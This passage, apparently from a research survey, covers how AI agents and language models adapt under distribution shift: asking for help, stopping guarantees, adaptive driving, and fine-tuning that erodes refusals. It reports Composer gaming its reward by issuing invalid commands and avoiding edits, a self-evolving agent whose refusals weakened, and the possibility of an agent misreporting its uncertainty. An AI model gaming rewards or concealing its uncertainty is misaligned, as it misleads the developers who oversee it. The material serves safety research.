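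The objection also depends on what counts as adapting. Richens and Everitt sensibly measure adaptation by the reward the designer intended, so by their definition the CoinRun agent failed to adapt. A test that measured only how far the agent travelled and how often it died would have missed this failure. Any test of an adaptive agent should therefore include situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes lead to different actions.

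The objection is weaker when a person supplies the goal directly. For example, a walking robot that estimates friction while following a commanded direction and speed is unlikely to change its destination because the floor is wet. The objection is stronger for agents that learn their goals from examples or rewards, so their adaptation should not be judged by skill alone.

### Detecting uncertainty and asking for help

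Plaut's research agenda assumes that distribution shift is inevitable and that no reward function written or learned in advance will be right everywhere. Agents should therefore detect when they are uncertain or in unfamiliar situations, and then act cautiously. They could ask a person for help, and do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives. Constant supervision is a poor substitute because people are too few and too slow to check every action, and an AI system that does the checking may misgeneralise too.

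Plaut and colleagues tested this approach in CoinRun. At each step, the agent could continue or hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. They measured how much reward each method earned for a given rate of asking. The two best methods were simple. One asked for help when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold. The other asked at random, with the same small probability at every step.

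The random method works because an agent heading for the wrong goal takes longer. With a 0.2% chance of asking at each step, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has about a 10% chance of asking for help, while one still playing after 500 steps has a 63% chance. In CoinRun, going to the wall only wastes time, but the method would be useless if the wrong goal caused immediate harm.

More sophisticated detectors, including one based on an ensemble of networks, did no better than asking for help at the start of randomly chosen levels. Plaut suggests that a small yellow coin in a new position is a much subtler change than researchers usually design detectors to catch. The image contains only familiar objects in a new arrangement. Plaut describes even the best results as a moderate success, so detection, the first half of the agenda, is still a weak point.

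A deceptive agent could also avoid asking for help or misreport its uncertainty. Plaut accepts this and proposes the method for use during training, not for catching such agents after release. During training, an agent that is uncertain about its true objective has a reason to ask. This is reasonable for an agent whose goals are still forming, but the method offers little protection if training has already gone wrong.

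Asking also becomes impractical when there are too many agents for each supervisor. Plaut thinks developers should not deploy agents in high-stakes settings unless people can at least partly supervise them. But commercial pressure may lead developers to deploy them anyway, so the agenda includes research on how agents can be cautious without outside help.

### A guarantee for stopping in time

Goel and colleagues' work on selective imitation provides a guarantee for an agent that stops instead of asking for help. The agent imitates an expert, such as a human driver, using recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the training environment but only the situations in the new one. For example, a company might have steering data from its own cars but only dashcam footage from another city.

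Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, extends PQ learning to a sequence of actions:

1. Keep every policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions, and choose one of them to run.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small set of the others as validators.
3. Run the chosen policy until any validator would act differently, and stop before taking that action.

The agent behaves exactly as the expert would until its first departure from what the expert would do, so it only needs to stop before then. The expert's policy is among those that match the recordings, and the algorithm selects validators that are likely to disagree early enough to stop the agent, whichever of those policies is the expert's.

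This could also deal with some wrongly learned goals. In CoinRun, a coin-seeking policy and a wall-seeking policy would both match the training recordings. If both were among the candidates, the agent should usually stop where they would act differently, given enough recordings of the expert with the coin in new places.

The guarantee for deterministic policies has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's rate of stopping in the training environment is at most

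6 × √(6k ln|Π| / n), where k = log₂(5/δ), rounded up

Here n is the number of recordings from each environment and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The same expression limits the extra cost the agent incurs in the new environment before stopping, as a fraction of the largest possible cost of a task. With 1,000 candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a million recordings from each environment, the limit is about 10%. With 100 million recordings from each, it is about 1%. Goel and colleagues proved that the dependence on √n is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. Adding steps to the task does not by itself weaken this guarantee, as it would weaken one based on checking each step separately.

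The new environment can respond to actions in any way, but the agent needs recordings of the expert acting there. Goel and colleagues' example of a car that pulls over in a blizzard therefore requires footage of the expert driving in blizzards. The model also assigns no penalty for stopping or for anything that happens afterward. That is roughly right for a robot arm that freezes in place, but not for a car that stops in the fast lane.

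### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash. Suppose noisy camera images give a car a 4% chance of crashing before the next exit, and adapting reduces this to 3%. Suppose also that stopping in its lane carries a 3.5% chance of a similar crash. The car should then stop if it cannot adapt and continue if it can. On a quiet street where stopping carries a 0.1% chance, it should stop whether or not it can adapt. In this example, adaptation changes the decision only when the risk of stopping is between 3% and 4%.

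Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested whether updates during driving can reduce the risk of continuing to drive. Their method adjusts some of a driving model's normalisation parameters using the entropy of the model's perception outputs, as in Tent, and the distance between where the model's earlier plan placed the car and where the car went. The system keeps an update only if it would have improved that earlier plan, and otherwise restores the previous parameters.

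With severe camera noise, the UniAD model had a collision rate of 0.95%, compared with 0.29% on clean images. Adaptation reduced the rate to 0.72%, removing about a third of the increase. This improvement depended on the check on updates, without which the rate was 0.96%. Using the planning signal without entropy reduced the average error in the planned path from 1.38 to 1.29 metres but raised the collision rate to 0.99%, so a smaller path error does not guarantee safer driving.

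Those results come from recorded journeys, in which the model's plans did not control the car. Fang and colleagues also ran five models in a simulator where their actions did have consequences. The table shows the share of ten routes that included a collision:

| Driving model | Clean images | Noisy images, frozen | Noisy images, adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 70% | 70% |
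| TCP-traj | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| TransFuser++ | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| SimLingo | 20% | 40% | 30% |

Collisions became less common for three models and did not change for two. With only ten routes, a difference of one collision could easily be due to chance. When Fang and colleagues tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best driving score, which probably makes the method look better than it is.

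The study did not compare adapting with slowing down or pulling over, and it did not test motorway driving separately. But a car that collides on 30% to 80% of routes after adapting should not keep driving as normal. Adaptation is probably better used here to keep the car under control while it moves to a safe place to stop. Deciding when to do that would require a detector, and Fang and colleagues leave when to start and pause adaptation to future work.

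Engineers can also train a fallback that keeps the agent moving. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a walking policy for a commercial four-legged robot fitted with a depth camera. When the images become unreliable, a gate blocks them and the robot walks using only its joint and balance sensors. To prevent rapid switching, the gate closes when the reliability score falls below 0.5 but reopens only at 0.8.

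In simulation with badly corrupted images, the robot crossed rough ground, slopes and stairs in 95% to 100% of trials. A version trained to walk without vision but without the gate succeeded in 73% to 96%. A version never trained to walk without vision failed every time, so most of the benefit came from preparing the fallback in advance. Wang and colleagues left gaps and high platforms out of this test because a robot cannot prepare for them without seeing them, so the robot would still need to stop if its camera failed on the way to a gap.

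## Language models that adapt after release

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Developers train it on a vast collection of documents and then often freeze it. Its behaviour can still change after release, and some of these changes last much longer than others:

| Way of meeting new data | What drives the change | What persists | How to undo it |
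|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pretraining | Next-token prediction on the training data | The released weights (the network's parameters) | Install another model |
| In-context learning | Instructions and examples in the prompt | Nothing after the conversation | Start a new conversation |
| Test-time training | Usually next-token prediction on the text at hand | Changed weights, until the text or task ends | Restore the released weights |
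| Retrieval and stored memory | Documents, past results and feedback | Text in a database | Delete the text |
| Continual updating | New documents or users' reactions | Changed weights for all later users | Reinstall saved weights |

Broad pretraining makes the other four less necessary. Most of the training text comes from web crawls run over the past 10 to 20 years, according to *TiC-LM* (2025), so few everyday topics are missing from a new model's training data. But the crawls end on some date, so if a regulator withdraws a drug the following month, the released weights still encode it as approved.

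### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a change in a model's answers that comes from the prompt, while the weights stay fixed. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to sort written X-ray reports. The model treats a faint haze as pneumonia, but the hospital has adopted a standard that counts it only if the patient has a fever. Staff put two examples in the prompt:

- Faint haze, no fever: normal.
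- Faint haze on the left, no fever: normal.

The next report describes a faint haze and no fever, and the model now answers "normal".

A Bayesian calculation shows how two examples can be enough. Suppose the old standard starts with a probability of 90% and the new one with 10%, and each label follows the standard in force 95% of the time. After one example whose label fits the new standard but not the old, the probability of the new standard is 0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 68%. After a second such example, it is about 98%. A language model's answers can shift in a similar way, though the model may not calculate anything like this.

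The model can adapt to this concept shift because the prompt contains labelled examples. Deleting them restores the old behaviour exactly, but two mislabelled examples would have changed the answer just as quickly.

Longer prompts can hold more examples, but models often fail to use them. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) attributes this to "score dilution" in attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens. Attention gives every earlier token a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. If the relevant token scores 5 points above all the others, it gets 60% of the weight among 100 tokens but only 0.15% among 100,000. It would need a lead of about 12 points to get 60% again.

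### Training on the text at hand

Test-time training can increase that lead. The method in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* takes a few gradient steps on the given text, changing only how the model forms its queries, which help determine which parts of the text it attends to. This improved results across several models and long-text benchmarks and was a better use of computing time than having the model write out more reasoning.

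Other methods use the weights as a memory. Suppose a model gives "Osei" a 1% chance of following "Dr", with the rest spread thinly over thousands of names, and then reads a letter that mentions Dr Osei. A gradient step of size 2, applied directly to the logits, raises the probability to about 7%, and another step after a second mention raises it to 32%. Nobody has to label anything because the letter supplies the correct next token.

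Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, applied this to texts of 128,000 tokens:

1. Read a block of about 1,000 tokens and predict each one from those before it.
2. Average the next-token loss over the block and take one gradient step to reduce it.
3. Read the next block with the updated weights, and continue to the end of the text.

The model also keeps ordinary attention over the latest 8,000 tokens, because the weights cannot store anything from a block until the block ends. Updates change only some layers in the last quarter of the network. A frozen layer beside each updated part protects what the model learned in pretraining.

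Ordinary pretraining finds weights that predict well as they are, which may not be the best starting point for further updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore simulated the updates during training and chose starting weights that kept the loss low as the updates proceeded. In a small test of networks without attention, updates barely helped an ordinarily trained network, but a network trained with simulated updates did almost as well as one with full attention. The developer has to plan for test-time training before release, as with the rotation task for images.

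On 128,000 tokens of text, a 3-billion-parameter model using the method had a lower loss than a standard model with full attention and ran 2.7 times faster. Among smaller models, the method had a loss of 2.805, compared with 2.827 for attention to recent tokens alone, which is equivalent to giving the correct token about 2% more probability on average.

However, average loss can hide missing details. The method compresses the text and discards much of it, so full attention may still be safer for finding one dose in a long medical record. The service must also restore the original weights after each text. Niu and colleagues warn that user-specific information can otherwise leak into other contexts. In a hospital, one patient's record could affect an answer about another patient.

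*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a version that calculates the weight change with a direct formula instead of gradient descent.

### Memory that outlasts a conversation

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. A hospital can therefore replace an outdated drug guideline without retraining the model. Agents can also add their own entries to the collection. Niu and colleagues describe systems that keep a history of conversations and others that record strategies from earlier successes and failures.

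The weights stay frozen in all of these systems, but the agent's behaviour can still change. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, before and after it accumulated strategies from its own work. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In a separate customer-service scenario, particular incidents in the agent's experience could trigger an abrupt change.

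Deleting the memory would undo this, but staff would first have to notice the problem and find the entries responsible. *SEABench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that revise their own memory and tools, criticizes the earlier study for comparing only overall safety before and after, which does not show which failures came from the stored experience and which were chance. An operator who logs every entry could investigate a failure by repeating the request several times with and without a given entry, since a model's answers vary.

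### Updating a deployed model

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains models on the reactions of its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the process for its coding model, Composer:

1. Release a version and collect billions of tokens from its interactions with users.
2. Turn the users' reactions into rewards, and adjust all the weights to increase the expected reward.
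3. Run the new version on a set of tests, and release it if there is no significant decline.

A cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison of versions among users, edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

Composer also learned two bad habits from the rewards. The system originally discarded examples that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because code it did not write could not earn a penalty. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but the reward favoured it even when the request was clear enough. After noticing that Composer was making fewer edits, Jackson and colleagues changed the reward.

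They argue that real users expose such tricks more readily than simulated tests do. That is plausible for failures that users notice, but code with a hidden security flaw could earn the same reward as secure code.

Learning from use can also help a model better decide when not to respond. Cursor used a similar method to train Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to about 54.

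### Forgetting old text

Training a language model on new documents can improve its knowledge of recent events but make it forget older knowledge. *TiC-LM* tested this in more than 150 experiments that gave models web crawls one at a time, in chronological order. Models trained only on the new crawls forgot a significant amount about the older ones. Replay, which mixes old documents into the new training data, was essential for keeping performance on the early crawls.

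Developers who download a model often lack its original training data. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) looked for a remedy for forgetting that does not need this data. They froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and traced forgetting mainly to the output embeddings of tokens that are rare in the new text. An output embedding is the vector that the last layer uses to calculate a token's logit.

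The softmax helps explain this. Each training step raises the logit of the token that came next and lowers the others. A long run of Korean text therefore lowers the logits of many English tokens a little at each step and rarely raises them.

A one-line change to the optimiser removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven of eight configurations that were stable, without reducing what the models learned from the new text. These models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In a test on Korean text, combining the change with replay removed 79.8% of the forgetting. Han and colleagues recovered less than 5% of the loss when they tried to repair the embeddings after training, which is a reason for developers to keep a copy of the old weights.

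Measurements of forgetting can also guide replay. *Replay on Demand* (2026) compares the current model's loss on old documents with the original model's. If the loss on one document has risen from 2.0 to 2.3 while the loss on another has stayed at 2.0, there is more reason to replay the first. The method can detect forgetting only if it raises the loss on the available documents. It could miss a model becoming much more likely to answer dangerous questions if the model still predicts old web pages as well as before.

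### Harmless training and weaker refusals

Safety tests run before release cover only the released weights. Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can weaken those refusals, even when the new training data is harmless.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most versions were trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. Each LoRA run used 1,600 harmless examples from one of five datasets. The researchers then measured how often each version complied with harmful requests.

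Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. In the seven main models, training on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset raised compliance in all 21 runs, by a median of 22 points. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, but the maths problems raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. One version of Llama 3.1 began to answer a request for instructions on robbing a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused it after training on maths. Retraining all the weights did more damage than LoRA and left compliance rates of 41% to 84%.

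Repeating the training with a different random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A safety test of one fine-tuned version is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the developer used the same data and settings for both.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the models' internal features still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a linear classifier on each original model's features and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the classifiers separated harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. Just before the answer began, the gap between the two had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

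This is encouraging because a monitor that reads the features at the end of each request could still flag harmful requests after an update. However, the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to separate. Even before fine-tuning, the classifier flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from other sources at its original threshold. An operator would need to set the threshold again using more varied requests.

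Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaves against its designers' intentions well outside coding. Tests that cover only coding could miss this.

### Damage in one language

Tests in one language can also miss damage in another. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. They gave it 291 harmful requests in four languages. The table shows how often an automatic safety classifier (a guard) flagged the answers, averaged over three training runs. SafeGrad is a method designed to protect safety during fine-tuning.

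| | English | Korean | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.9% | 5.2% | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| Change after ordinary fine-tuning, in points | +0.9 | +12.7 | +4.4 | +0.3 |
| Change after fine-tuning with SafeGrad, in points | −2.9 | +4.4 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

Removing the Korean examples from the training data did not prevent the rise in Korean. A developer who trained in English and Chinese and tested only in English would have missed it.

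The guard overestimated the increase in unsafe answers, though. In one training run, its figure was 14.1 points, while three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who did not know which model had written each answer, found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. The share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the guard flagged also rose by 5.5 points after fine-tuning, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style.

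The model could become less safe even when it improved at the new task. When Nikkumbh and colleagues instead trained it to summarise news, its summaries scored considerably higher on a standard measure of overlap with human-written ones. But the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that the guard flagged still rose by 4.5 percentage points. An update gate that tests only accuracy, like SHIFT-JEV's, could have accepted this update.

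### Safeguards and their costs

SafeGrad removes the part of a training step that conflicts with safety. Suppose the gradient of the task loss is (3, 1) and the gradient of a safety loss calculated on examples of refusals is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. Adding 0.2 times the safety gradient to the task gradient gives (2.8, 1.4), whose dot product with the safety gradient is zero. A small step against the new gradient still lowers the task loss and leaves the safety loss roughly unchanged.

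The safety loss in this experiment used only 47 refusals from the original model. SafeGrad kept the Korean rate 8.4 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, but did not return it to its starting level. Copying the same 47 refusals into the training data five times, a simple form of replay, reduced the Korean rate further but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) tests another safeguard on two models trained on maths problems. The method preserved refusals much better than ordinary LoRA and remained competitive at maths. The drop in maths accuracy was clearer in a separate test with harmful fine-tuning data, where a Qwen model scored 63.5% with RefusalGuard and 72.5% with ordinary LoRA.

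The paper also reports that ordinary LoRA training on maths substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no change in the same model with the same dataset. Differences in training settings and safety tests may explain the conflicting results. A developer cannot assume that a dataset is safe just because it did no damage in someone else's experiment.

Frequent updates make testing even harder. A model that changes every five hours goes through about 144 versions in a month. If each update raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 0.1 percentage points, a test of any single update would probably miss the change, but the total increase would be about 14 points. Developers should therefore compare each version with the original release as well as with the one before it.

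### The risk of staying frozen

Freezing a language model's weights keeps the model as it was when tested, but the conditions it is used in still change. People invent new ways of getting around refusals, and medical advice that was correct at release can become dangerous. Niu and colleagues' concern about such changes is reasonable, but their claim that a frozen model "inevitably degrades" when its data drift is too strong, because some shifts are harmless.

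Suppose a frozen model complies with 1% of familiar attacks and 60% of a new kind. An update lowers compliance with the new kind to 10% but raises compliance with familiar attacks to 6%. If a fifth of attacks are of the new kind, the frozen model complies with 12.8% of all attacks and the updated one with 6.8%. The updated model is safer only if the new kind makes up more than about 9% of attacks.

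Experiments have directly measured the damage from fine-tuning, but the evidence against freezing a model comes mostly from general findings about drift. A fairer comparison would test a frozen model and its updated versions every month on the same newly collected attacks and the original safety tests.

Developers can also adapt a system without changing the model's tested weights. For example, they can supply new medical guidelines through retrieval and update a separate filter to block new attacks. The filter may still block legitimate requests, and the whole system needs another safety test whenever the documents or the filter change.
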